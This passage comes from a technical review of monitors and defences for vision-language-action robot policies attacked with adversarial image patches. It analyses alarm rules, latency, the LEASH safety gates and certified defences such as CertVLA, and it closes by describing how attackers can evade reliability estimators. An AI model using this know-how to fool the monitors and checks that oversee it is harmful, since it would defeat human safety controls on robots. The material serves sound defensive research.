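Real frames aren't independent, since a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next. In an extreme case, where the 60 frames fall into six groups of ten and every frame in a group gets the same verdict, the chance of a false fallback is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, under either rule. That is much lower than with independent frames for the one-alarm rule, but ten times higher for the two-alarm rule. Correlation also affects missed attacks, because a patch that escapes detection once is likely to escape again.

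Published false-alarm rates per frame are hard to interpret. Wang, Xu and Li's detector raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean OpenVLA frames. If those errors were independent, 64% of 60-frame runs would include at least one. Yet average success on clean images didn't fall, so either the false alarms cluster in a few runs or briefly masking part of a clean image does little harm.

### Trading delay against false alarms

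The standard compromise is the cumulative-sum test, applied here to an estimator's verdicts instead of a sensor's residuals. If the estimator returns only "alarm" or "no alarm", each check adds to a running sum the logarithm of the ratio between that verdict's probability under attack and its probability without one. With 60% detection and 1% false alarms, an "alarm" verdict adds ln(0.60/0.01) = 4.1 and a "no alarm" verdict adds ln(0.40/0.99) = −0.9, but the sum can't fall below zero.

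If the threshold is 5 and the verdicts are alarm, quiet, alarm, the sum goes from 4.1 to 3.2 to 7.3, and the robot falls back at the third check. A rule that requires two alarms in a row would not yet have triggered the fallback. The table compares several rules for this estimator, assuming independent checks.

| Rule | False fallback in 60 clean checks | Average checks before fallback under attack |
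|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 45% | 1.7 |
| Two alarms in a row | 0.6% | 4.4 |
| Three alarms in a row | 0.006% | 9.1 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 2% | 3.4 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 8.5 | 0.08% | 5.1 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8.5 delays the response by 1.7 checks and makes false fallbacks more than 20 times rarer. In general, the delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially. This favourable trade-off depends on false alarms being independent from one check to the next. A reflection that causes three false alarms in a row adds 12 to the sum, which exceeds both thresholds. Engineers should therefore measure false alarms over whole tasks instead of calculating them from single frames.

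### Error rates over whole episodes

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports rates of this kind. Its monitors detect whether a policy is failing, not whether its input is sound, and Agia did not test them against attacks. But he counts errors by episode, as a robot's owner would. If the monitor raises an alarm at any point, a failed episode counts as caught and a successful one counts as a false alarm.

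STAC, one of Agia's monitors, compares overlapping action chunks. A policy often replaces a chunk before the robot has finished it, so the old and new chunks both contain plans for the same few moments. STAC samples many chunks each time, measures the statistical distance between the two sets of overlapping plans, and adds up these distances over the episode. Agia sets the alarm threshold from complete successful episodes. Unlike the total in a true cumulative-sum test, this one never falls, so a slow but successful run could eventually trigger an alarm.

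The second monitor uses GPT-4o to judge from a video of the run whether the robot is making progress. The table shows results for two simulated robot arms closing a box, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

| Monitor | Failed episodes caught (%) | Successful episodes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the policy's features to past runs | 94 | 30 |
| GPT-4o, one image | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, video | 77 | 9 |
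| STAC | 99 | 6 |
| STAC or GPT-4o with video | 100 | 13 |

The similarity monitor flagged every run under unfamiliar conditions, although the policy still succeeded in 41% of them, which supports Römer and colleagues' point about unusual input. Combining STAC with GPT-4o caught every failure, but the combination's false alarms nearly equalled the sum of theirs. The combination is more useful when the policy acts consistently while failing, for example by smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. STAC alone caught only 44% of these failures, while the combination caught 93%.

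On a real robot that pushed a chair, the combined monitor caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. This result is encouraging, but ten successful runs are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2% from one of 30%.

A monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear formula to estimate from π0.5's internal values how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. In simulation, its AUROC for whole episodes was 0.909, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% it had caught only 19% of failed runs by the halfway point and 64% by the end. Some of the failed runs may have gone wrong only in the second half, so the halfway figure may overstate the monitor's delay.

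### What a late verdict means

Suppose an observer, a judge and an executor each take 0.4 seconds, and each needs the previous one's output. The robot gets its plan 1.2 seconds after the camera took the picture. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot has travelled 0.6 metres by then, so the plan is based on a partly outdated view of the scene. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent diagnosing a problem may itself cause a collision.

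A robot arm can stop and wait while its inputs are checked, but the objects around it may keep moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay with simulated targets that moved at 0.1 metres a second. A delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves only a centimetre, cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. The delays came from the policy's own computation, but a check that runs before the robot moves would have the same effect.

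Wen and colleagues separate two kinds of harm. Stale images hurt tasks that need precision, and pauses hurt tasks that need continuous motion. If the robot carries out *H* actions from each chunk and waits *L* steps for the next one, the average age of the image behind an action is

(*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps.

With *H* = 5, *L* = 2 and 50 milliseconds per step, the average age is 4 steps, or 0.2 seconds. Adding a check that takes 0.4 seconds raises *L* to 10 and the average age to 0.6 seconds. The robot would then stand still for ten of every fifteen steps.

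Most tests of VLA defences use LIBERO, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it. Wen and colleagues point out that delay in such a test lengthens the task but doesn't directly affect whether it succeeds. A defence could therefore keep its full success rate on LIBERO and still be too slow for a robot handling objects on a moving conveyor belt.

### How long the checks take

An estimator that reuses the policy's features can be almost instantaneous. Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula takes 0.026 milliseconds on a graphics card, not counting the policy's own computation. Wang, Xu and Li's detector probably takes longer, because it does more arithmetic on every image token.

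Methods that run the policy on many masked copies of an image are much slower. One query of π0.5 takes 84 milliseconds in *When to Switch* (2026) and 150 milliseconds in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026). Running 30 masked copies one after another would take 30 times as long. Processing several copies together on a graphics card would save some of that time.

Language models vary most in delay. Robometer, a vision-language monitor with 4 billion parameters, took 550 milliseconds per check in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer Agia's questions about videos. The newest figures, from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), are about 12 seconds for GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, and 1.5 to 2 seconds for "decision models", which return a score or a choice instead of writing text.

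The table converts these times into the distance a robot covers at 0.5 metres a second. The rows with several calls are estimates, calculated as the time for one call multiplied by the number of calls. The hardware differs between rows.

| Check | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula on existing features | 0.026 ms | about 0.01 mm |
| One extra policy query | 84–150 ms | 4–8 cm |
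| Vision-language monitor, 4 billion parameters | 0.55 s | 28 cm |
| 30 masked policy queries | 2.5–4.5 s | 1.3–2.3 m |
| Three decision-model calls | 4.5–6 s | 2.3–3 m |
| Three general-purpose model calls | 36 s | 18 m |

Some calls in a pipeline may take much longer than others. In *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (2026), one call describes what changed in a video and another judges progress from the description. The first call accounts for over 90% of the delay, about 25 seconds with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model. If Chang and colleagues' pipeline behaves similarly, speeding up the observer would reduce the delay far more than speeding up the judge.

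### LEASH and its three gates

LEASH shows the false alarms and delay that fast checks cause in a complete system. It places three gates around a language model that controls a robot arm. One reviews the user's instruction, another reviews each proposed action, and the last reviews irreversible steps, such as opening the gripper, just before they happen. The gates receive the camera images but don't test whether the images are accurate.

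A task needs ten or more gate calls of 1.5 seconds each, which should add at least 15 seconds, but the average run lengthened only from 245.2 to 249.3 seconds, or 1.66%. This difference probably understates the time the gates take, since they can also shorten runs by ending unsafe tasks early, and the confidence intervals with and without them overlap. The percentage is small mainly because the robot is slow, taking about four minutes per run. Each gate call takes about 18 times as long as one query of π0.5.

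The faster gates are less accurate. GPT-6 Luna classified 86% of instructions correctly, the default decision model Jev 81%, and OpenAI's Decisions API 67%. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm, no run caused harm with either Luna or Jev, but the robot finished safely in 88% of runs with Luna and 81% with Jev.

Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 98% to 100% for the other two gates, but only for actions that the gates approved. The robot never carries out a rejected action, so the experimenters couldn't label it as safe or unsafe. Their figures therefore don't include the false-rejection rate, which an owner would need to predict how often the robot will stop unnecessarily.

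### Checking less often, or in parallel

Many policies use only the image at the start of each action chunk, so an estimator needs to check only that image. At 20 actions a second, with 16 actions per chunk, a one-minute task needs 75 checks instead of 1,200. But rules that require several alarms become slower. The cumulative-sum test with a threshold of 5 needs 3.4 checks on average, which would take 2.7 seconds.

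The estimator can also run in parallel with the policy, so that the robot doesn't have to pause. *IntentNav* (2026) does this on a wheeled robot. A vision-language model takes 1.28 seconds to choose the next waypoint while the robot keeps driving to the current one. An object detector, which takes 11.5 milliseconds, runs at the same time. The robot queries the model when it is half a metre from its current waypoint, so the answer arrives in time if the robot drives no faster than about 0.39 metres a second.

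Running the reliability check in parallel removes the pause, but the result still arrives late. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) describes this weakness in robots that pair a slow reasoning model with a fast policy. While the slow model works, the policy acts on guidance that doesn't reflect recent changes.

The robot can compensate by slowing down. If its speed is *v*, the verdict takes *t* seconds and the brakes slow it by *d* metres per second squared, it stops after

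*vt* + *v*²/(2*d*).

With *t* = 1.2, *d* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the stopping distance is 0.73 metres. To stop within 0.3 metres, the robot would have to slow to about 0.23 metres a second, less than half its original speed. A slow estimator can therefore make every journey take longer, even if it never raises a false alarm.

### Smaller models, and a fast check before a slow one

In distillation, developers train a small model to copy a large one's answers. A distilled estimator should preferably return a score, because even a small model takes a long time to write out its reasoning. Small monitors can compete with large ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula came close to a version of Robometer trained further on the same tasks (an AUROC of 0.909 against 0.922) and was about 20,000 times faster. *ReAP* (2026) reports that a lightweight monitor was both faster and more accurate than Robometer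 on LIBERO's Long tasks. This is indirect evidence for distillation, since Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their formula on successful demonstrations rather than a larger model's verdicts.

Another solution is to use a slow model only when a fast one finds something unusual. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built for drones. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a vector and compares it with vectors from normal flights, which takes 0.028 seconds. If none are similar, a larger model works out whether the anomaly is dangerous. When GPT-4 did this, it took 18.9 seconds on average to write out its reasoning.

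The drone's planner accounts for this wait. It keeps several recovery routes that are identical for the first *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the slow model may take. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, usually slowing down, so every route is still available when the answer arrives. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area that the slow model chose. It did so in only 23% of cases with the earlier two-plan controller, which ignores the wait, and in 15% when it began planning a recovery only after detecting the danger. But the simulation allowed the slow model 1.5 seconds to answer, far less than the 18.9 seconds measured for GPT-4.

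The second check also helps when the base rate is low. On text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 recommended a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If the two checks made independent errors, applying those rates to the 1,098 alarms in the opening example would leave about 88 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 47% of alarms would be correct instead of 9%.

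Later designs do the slow work before any alarm. FORTRESS, the system in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), periodically uses large models during normal operation to identify safe places to go and anticipate possible failures. When a monitor triggers the fallback, the robot only has to compute a route. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) makes one vision-language call at the start of a task, which takes 7 seconds, and then checks each frame in 30 milliseconds. That suits a fixed workspace, but the initial call can't account for a sign that someone puts up later. In both the 2024 system and FORTRESS, a bad input that the fast monitor misses doesn't trigger a fallback, however good the slow model is.

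## What can be proved about a separated defence

Suppose someone sticks a patch on a table where a robot has to pick up a mug. A proof about the robot's defence might show that no such patch can change the estimator's judgement of reliability, that the robot's next movement stays close to the one it would have made without the patch, or that the robot ends up holding the mug. None of these claims implies the next, though people often confuse them. The estimator can keep returning "reliable" while the patch makes the policy choose the wrong movement, and a movement that is only a centimetre off can still knock the mug over.

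### Keeping the verdict stable

Randomised smoothing can give any classifier, including a reliability estimator, a certificate for its verdict. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the estimator on all of them and returns the most common verdict. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ on every colour value. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most common verdict and *p*₂ that of the runner-up. Then no change to the image smaller than

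R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

can alter the smoothed verdict. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. The formula measures a change by its L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.32 when colour values run from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the image produces a cloud of nearby images, 90% of which get the same verdict. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two verdicts, and the original image lies 1.28 standard deviations from it. Moving the image 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32 straight towards the boundary would make the two verdicts equally likely. With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

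A radius of 0.32 is tiny for an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 16 steps out of 255 gives an L2 size of (16/255) × √150,528, or about 24, which is 76 times the radius. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers changes of only about a fifth of one step. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or about 1.7, so the certificate doesn't cover even a one-pixel sticker.

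Using more noisy copies increases R only a little. If 1,000 copies all get the same verdict, we can be 99.9% confident that *p*₁ is at least 0.993, which raises R to about 0.62. Adding more noise to each copy doesn't solve the problem either. To reach a radius of 24 with *p*₁ = 0.9, σ would have to be about 19, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no estimator could make out anything in an image that noisy.

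Chang and colleagues claim that randomised smoothing gives their pipeline certified robustness against noise of limited size. Their paper doesn't state σ, the probabilities or a radius, and it defers the proof to a supplement that doesn't accompany the public preprint, so the proof could not be examined. The pipeline they tested probably didn't use smoothing, because they put its overhead at three model calls instead of one, and smoothing the verdict over 1,000 noisy copies would take 1,000 calls each to the observer and the judge.

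In their own test with noise of up to 16 steps, the attacker still got its chosen plan in 34% to 56% of cases. This result is compatible with a certificate of radius 0.32, but it shows how little protection such a certificate would give. Even with a much larger radius, the stable verdict may be wrong, and the executor's plan can change while the verdict stays the same, because the executor also reads the noisy image.

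### Whether an attacker must fool both parts

Chang and colleagues also argue that an attacker has to deceive the observer and the judge at once. They call these requirements disjoint constraints and conclude that the split raises the minimum difficulty of an attack.

As with an estimator and a policy, the benefit depends on how often the observer and the judge fail together. If 20% of candidate attacks fool each part, 4% fool both when the errors are independent, and 20% fool both when the errors always coincide. The observer and the judge use the same model, so some overlap in their errors is likely, but Chang and colleagues don't report how large it is.

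Even a 4% attack success rate wouldn't stop an attacker who can privately test signs on a copy of the pipeline. The attacker would need 25 tries on average to find a sign that works, compared with five at 20%. The lower rate adds effort but doesn't guarantee that the defence will hold.

Counting the parts of a separated defence doesn't give a lower bound on the attacker's effort, since some attacks may work only because of the split. Adding a check that can only block actions can never help an attacker, because any attack that gets past it would also have succeeded without it. But the observer and the judge also give the executor a transcript and, after a "helpful" verdict, remove the user's instruction. This is how adding the observer alone could make misleading messages more successful, as it did with Gemini.

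### CertVLA's covering masks and double-mask check

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the robot's actions. The attacker may know the defence and may replace the pixels with anything in one region of the image that fits inside a square of P by P pixels. The region may move between policy queries.

CertVLA uses a grid of K square masks, an idea it takes from PatchCleanser, an earlier certified defence for image classifiers. If each mask is M pixels wide and neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart, at least one mask completely covers any permitted patch when

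P ≤ M − *s* + 1.

For example, masks 75 pixels wide that start 38 pixels apart can cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel image, 25 masks are enough, and the largest such patch takes up about 3% of the picture.

The defence doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It applies mask *i* and runs the policy. The resulting action, Aᵢ, is called the anchor.
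2. It keeps mask *i* in place, adds each of the K masks in turn, and runs the policy each time to get an action Aᵢⱼ.
3. If all K of these actions are close to the anchor, the robot carries out the anchor, and the query counts as certified. As soon as one isn't close, the defence moves on to the next *i*.
4. If no anchor passes, the robot carries out the one with the lowest score so far, without a certificate.

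What counts as "close" depends on the masks, because hiding the mug normally changes the action more than hiding a bare corner of the table. From clean runs, Lu and colleagues therefore work out a scale Qᵢⱼ for each pair of masks, such that the difference between Aᵢⱼ and Aᵢ is below Qᵢⱼ in 95% of queries. The score for the pair is

*z*ᵢⱼ = *d*(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. An anchor passes if none of its scores exceeds a shared tolerance, τ.

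The distance *d* is the average error across all the numbers in the part of the action chunk that the robot will carry out, with each error expressed as a fraction of its largest possible value. Because *d* is an average, one large error can have little effect on it. If the robot carries out eight actions of seven numbers each, opening the gripper fully at one step when it should stay closed adds only 1/56 to *d*.

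### An example with three masks

Suppose the policy outputs one number, the distance in centimetres to move the hand to the right, and the correct answer is about 5. A patch under mask 2 makes the policy output about 20 whenever the patch is visible. Let Q be 0.2 cm for every pair of different masks and τ be 2.

| First mask | Anchor (cm) | With mask 1 added | With mask 2 added | With mask 3 added | Largest score |
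|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 73.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 71 |

The defence starts with mask 1 as the anchor and rejects it after adding mask 2, because the output drops from 20.0 to 5.3. It then tries mask 2 as the anchor. All the actions in that row are within 0.3 cm of the anchor's, so the robot moves its hand 5.0 cm and the defence does not need the row for mask 3.

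Suppose the attacker uses a subtler patch, which changes the anchor for mask 1 to 5.7 cm instead of 20 cm. Adding mask 2 still removes the patch and gives 5.3 cm. The difference is 0.4 cm and the score is exactly 2, so this anchor can pass, and the robot moves 5.7 cm. With this pair of masks, the attacker can't push the action further without failing the check.

The theorem generalises this, because one of the second masks covers the patch whatever it looks like, so the defence compares the anchor with at least one action that the patch can't influence. A certified action is therefore within τQ of the action that the policy would choose for the clean image under the same two masks. The theorem doesn't bound its difference from the policy's action on the whole clean image. If the two masks hide the mug, the certified action and the policy's action on the masked clean image may be equally bad.

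Lu and colleagues extend the result to whole episodes. If every query is certified, every action chunk the robot carries out has this property. Each comparison starts from the position the robot has actually reached, not from where it would have been without the attack. In the example, a patch that added 0.4 cm to every movement could shift the hand by 4 cm over ten movements if the policy didn't correct for it. The policy may well correct for it, because it sees a new image each time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

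### Calibrating the tolerance

Lu and colleagues set τ from a second batch of clean episodes, separate from those that gave the scales Q. They give each episode one score,

S = max over queries of (min over anchors of (max over second masks of *z*ᵢⱼ)).

The innermost maximum is the smallest tolerance at which a given anchor would pass. The minimum selects the easiest anchor to pass for that query, and the outer maximum selects the query that needs the highest tolerance in the episode. Suppose a clean episode has two queries. In the first, the largest scores for the three anchors are 1.5, 1.2 and 3.0, so the query needs a tolerance of 1.2. In the second, they are 2.4, 1.8 and 5.0, so it needs 1.8. The episode score is therefore 1.8, and any lower tolerance would leave the episode uncertified. As with false alarms, a single query can decide the result for a long task.

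The team then uses conformal calibration, a way to choose a threshold without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. With *n* clean episodes in order of score, τ is the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and α is the acceptable rate of rejected clean episodes. With 99 episodes and α = 0.05, τ is the 95th lowest score. A new clean episode from the same mixture is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so its score is at or below τ with a probability of at least 95%. The method depends on the new episode really coming from the same mixture. In a different kitchen, the 95% may no longer hold. The theorem about covered patches doesn't depend on this assumption, so a certificate would still be valid there, but the robot might earn fewer of them.

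For their main results, Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the calibration guarantees a certificate for only half of clean episodes. A lower α would guarantee certificates for more of them, but it would also raise τ and so let an attacker shift the action further.

The calibration gives no guarantee for attacked episodes. On a clean image, any one passing anchor is enough for a certificate, but an attacker can choose where the patch goes. In the first query above, the third anchor needs a tolerance of 3.0, perhaps because mask 3 hides the mug. If τ is 2 and the patch lies under mask 3, that anchor fails, as it does on a clean image. The other anchors leave the patch visible, so the attacker can make their actions differ from those with mask 3 added, and then no anchor passes. A certificate is guaranteed whatever the attacker does only if every anchor passes on the clean image.

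### How often CertVLA certifies a run

Lu and colleagues tested the defence against patches and against adversarial textures on objects. The table gives average success rates over the four LIBERO suites. A run counts as certified only if the robot completed the task and every query passed.

| Policy | Patch, completed (%) | Patch, certified (%) | Texture, completed (%) | Texture, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
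| OpenVLA, tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These average rates are impressive for a provable defence, but some individual results are weak. On the Long suite with adversarial textures, OpenVLA completed only 37% of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT 40%. On the Spatial suite with patches, π0 completed 82% of tasks but was certified on only 36%. Lu and colleagues also had to train OpenVLA further on masked images, so an owner without access to the weights can't always add this defence. They don't give undefended success rates beside these figures, which makes it hard to judge how much performance the defence recovered.

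For image classifiers, a certified accuracy of 94% usually means that no permitted attack could push accuracy below 94%. CertVLA's figures are only the share of runs that were certified under the particular attacks tested, so a different patch in a worse place could lower them.

The figures also look too high for the stated calibration. With α = 0.5 and no tied scores, only about half of clean episodes should pass, and an attack shouldn't make passing easier. Yet the average certified rate across the table is about 75%. The main text doesn't explain the difference, but many calibration episodes may have had the same score, or they may have been harder to certify than the test episodes.

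On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and in four of ten with one. The defence raised the number of successes with the patch to six, of which three were certified. A gain of two trials in ten could easily be due to chance.

The size limit matters more on a real robot. A wrist camera moves towards the objects it films, so a small sticker can grow past P pixels in the image. The theorem then no longer applies, but the check can still pass, with no indication that the certificate is void. Raising P helps, but in the team's tests both success and certification fell as the certified patch size or the mask size increased. With an adversarial texture, the mask may have to cover the whole object the robot must handle.

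### Queries, time and separation

The algorithm runs the policy once on the unmasked image. If the first anchor passes, the algorithm makes one more query for the anchor and K for the second masks, for a total of K + 2. In the worst case, every anchor fails only on the last of its second masks, and the total is 1 + K + K². The three-mask example took 8 queries, between the minimum of 5 and the maximum of 13.

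The main text of *CertVLA* doesn't state how many masks the main experiments used or how long the defence took. One sensitivity test used an 8-by-8 grid. The table applies the query formula to that grid and to the 25-mask grid. It assumes that queries run one after another and take 84 milliseconds each, the faster of the two published times for π0.5.

| Masks | Fewest queries | Most queries | Shortest time | Longest time |
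|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27 | 651 | 2.3 s | 55 s |
| 64 | 66 | 4,161 | 5.5 s | 5.8 min |

Processing images in batches would shorten these times, and storing results would nearly halve the maximum, because applying masks 1 and 2 in either order produces the same image. Even so, the defence looks practical only for an arm whose task allows it to stand still between chunks.

CertVLA's guarantee also comes from a design that isn't fully separated. Its estimator judges an image by the policy's own actions, so *g* contains π in *r* = *g*(*x*, *c*). This is probably why a proof about actions is possible, since a fully separate estimator has no information about how the policy would react to the patch. However, anyone who replaces the policy must calibrate Q and τ again and may also have to train the new policy on masked images.

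### What task success would require

To extend the guarantee from individual actions to whole tasks, Lu and colleagues add a condition they call dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires the robot to complete the task in every run where each action it carries out is within the tolerance of a clean, double-masked action. If the condition holds and every query is certified, the robot completes the task.

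The logic is sound, but the condition assumes most of what an owner would want to know. It covers every sequence of slightly altered actions, so testing can refute it but not confirm it. It can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a mask that hides the mug at the moment of grasping, or a tolerance that is fine for a wide bowl but too loose for a keyhole. A certified run that failed its task within the stated limits would be a counterexample. Lu and colleagues count only certified runs that succeeded, so their results don't show how many such failures there were.

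### Passing an error bound to a safe controller

Control engineers use a different approach, which suits a separated design better. They assume that the perception component's error has a known limit, then prove that the controller is safe for every error within that limit.

Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle at speed *v* and must stay at least 0.3 m away. Let *s* be the true distance and define

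*h*(*s*) = *s* − 0.3.

The robot is safe as long as *h* isn't negative. A barrier function such as *h* comes with a rule that it may not shrink too fast as it approaches zero. Here the rule could be

*v* ≤ *h*(*s*),

with *v* in metres per second and *h* in metres. At 1.3 m the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s, at 0.4 m it may drive at 0.1 m/s, and at 0.3 m it must stop. If it always obeys the rule, it never crosses the line.

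The robot doesn't know *s*, only an estimate ŝ from its camera. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the true distance is at least ŝ − ε, and the robot is safe if it obeys

*v* ≤ ŝ − ε − 0.3.

A measurement-robust barrier function applies this idea by tightening the rule to cover every state consistent with the measurement. With ε = 0.2 m and an estimate of 1.3 m, the speed limit falls from 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s. The robot stops when its estimate reaches 0.5 m, though the true distance may be as much as 0.7 m. If the job requires it to get closer than that, the robot needs better perception, because the controller can't do the job safely with the current system.

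A perception contract lets the limit vary with the situation. It might require the estimate to be within 10% of the true distance in daylight, when the obstacle is between 0.3 m and 5 m away. The true distance is then at least ŝ/1.1, so an estimate of 1.3 m allows a speed of 1.3/1.1 − 0.3, or 0.88 m/s. One team can prove that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract allows, while another checks that the perception component meets the contract. Sinha and colleagues' fallback controller relies on a similar assumption, since its plans must work for every position error within stated limits.

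The argument is much stronger for the controller than for perception. The controller's half can be proved, but the perception half is usually only tested, because nobody can write down every image a camera might capture. An error that stays below 0.2 m in 10,000 test images is decent evidence about similar images, but an attacker has no reason to supply similar images. Suppose a patch makes an obstacle appear 2 m further away than it is. At a true distance of 1.3 m, the estimate is 3.3 m and the tightened rule permits 2.8 m/s, when even a robot with perfect sight should keep to 1 m/s. As with the Simplex architecture, the proof is still correct, but its assumptions no longer hold.

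Raising ε to 2 m would restore the proof, but the robot would then stop whenever its estimate fell to 2.3 m. Conformal calibration doesn't help either, because attacked images don't come from the same mixture as the calibration images.

A reliability estimator could fill this gap by detecting when the contract fails and triggering a fallback that doesn't need the camera. The robot is then unprotected only when the contract fails and the estimator misses it. If natural faults break the contract in one task in 1,000 and the estimator misses a tenth of them, this happens in one task in 10,000. An attacker can break the contract every time, so the guarantee then depends entirely on the estimator's miss rate under attack. The estimator or the perception component would need its own certificate against the attack to restore a proof. CertVLA doesn't supply a suitable one, because it limits the error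 in an action, whereas the controller needs a limit on the error in a distance.

### A ceiling on capability plus robustness

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, asks how good any VLA could be, whatever its design. The bound uses mutual information, written I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces the uncertainty about V. Let A* be an expert's action, A the policy's action on the clean image X, and Ã its action on the attacked image X̃, where the attacker has added the disturbance δ. Tai proves that

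I(A*; A) + [I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)] ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃).

The first term on the left is Tai's measure of capability, or how informative the policy's action is about the expert's. The bracket is the measure of robustness, or how much of the clean action survives the attack, minus any information the action carries about the disturbance. On the right, H(A*) is the entropy of the expert's actions, and I(X; X̃) is the information about the clean image that remains in the attacked one.

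The theorem assumes that the attack can influence the action only through the attacked image, and that the number of possible actions is finite. Rounding continuous actions to a fixed precision satisfies the second assumption. The theorem holds even if the attacker knows the image and the policy. It doesn't cover poisoned training data, hidden triggers or natural changes in the surroundings.

The proof bounds each term on the left side. Capability is at most H(A*), the entropy of the expert's action, because the policy's action can't provide more information about the expert's action than that. I(A; Ã) is at most I(X; X̃), because the two actions are computed from the two images and can't share more information than the images do. Subtracting I(A; δ), which is never negative, can't raise the left side.

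Tai's proof doesn't establish its conclusion that any change of architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. The proof sets a separate upper bound on each quantity and adds the two bounds, so a policy far below both could improve on both. Tai also constructs an artificial case in which one policy reaches both bounds at once. In that case, the correct action is to copy the observation, and the noise is unrelated to it.

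Current policies are far below the ceiling. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, with noise of up to 8 steps out of 255, the left side averages about 8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the right side about 3,900. Tai reports no violations in 308 test settings, but with a gap this large, a violation would have been very surprising. A tighter version measures the information left after the policy's vision encoder and gives a ceiling of 86 to 142 nats, of which capability uses 5% to 9%. That version applies only to a particular encoder, attack strength and defence.

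The robustness term is also a poor guide to whether the robot does the right thing. If a fixed patch made a robot swap left and right every time, its attacked actions would still be perfectly predictable from its clean ones, so it would get the same robustness score as a robot that the patch didn't affect. In Tai's own measurements on the Spatial suite, the robustness estimate rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.46 nats, as the noise grew from 2 to 16 steps, while task success fell from 83% to zero in tests of six runs per level.

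For a separated defence, the useful part of the theorem is its assumption that the attack reaches everything the policy uses. An estimator that computes its score from the attacked image alone is subject to the same ceiling, because it only processes X̃ further. If the attacker can't alter the joint readings or the images from a second camera, these parts of the observation increase the information that the clean and attacked observations share, and so raise the ceiling.

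## Attacks aimed at the reliability estimator

Most published detection rates for these defences come from attacks that were not designed to evade the estimator. The attacker optimised a patch to mislead the policy, and the estimator detected it through a side effect, such as unusual features or the appearance of a second robot arm. An attacker who knows which side effect the estimator measures can try to remove it. Keeping the defence secret offers little protection, because many robots run open models that anyone can download and test attacks on.

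PatchZero stopped a standard impersonation attack almost every time until the attacker took the defence into account. Researchers working on image classifiers had encountered this problem years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial images were not intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

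A separate estimator also gives the robot's owner more to defend. Without one, an attacker has to make the policy err. With one, the attacker can also try to keep the reliability score normal during an attack, which causes false trust, or make it abnormal when nothing important is wrong, which causes false rejection. The attacker can also exploit the response to an alarm. For example, an attacker might cause a defence that masks suspicious regions to mask the mug the robot has to pick up.

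### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that the gap in difficulty between detecting a doctored image and the seemingly harder task of working out what it originally showed is smaller than it appears.

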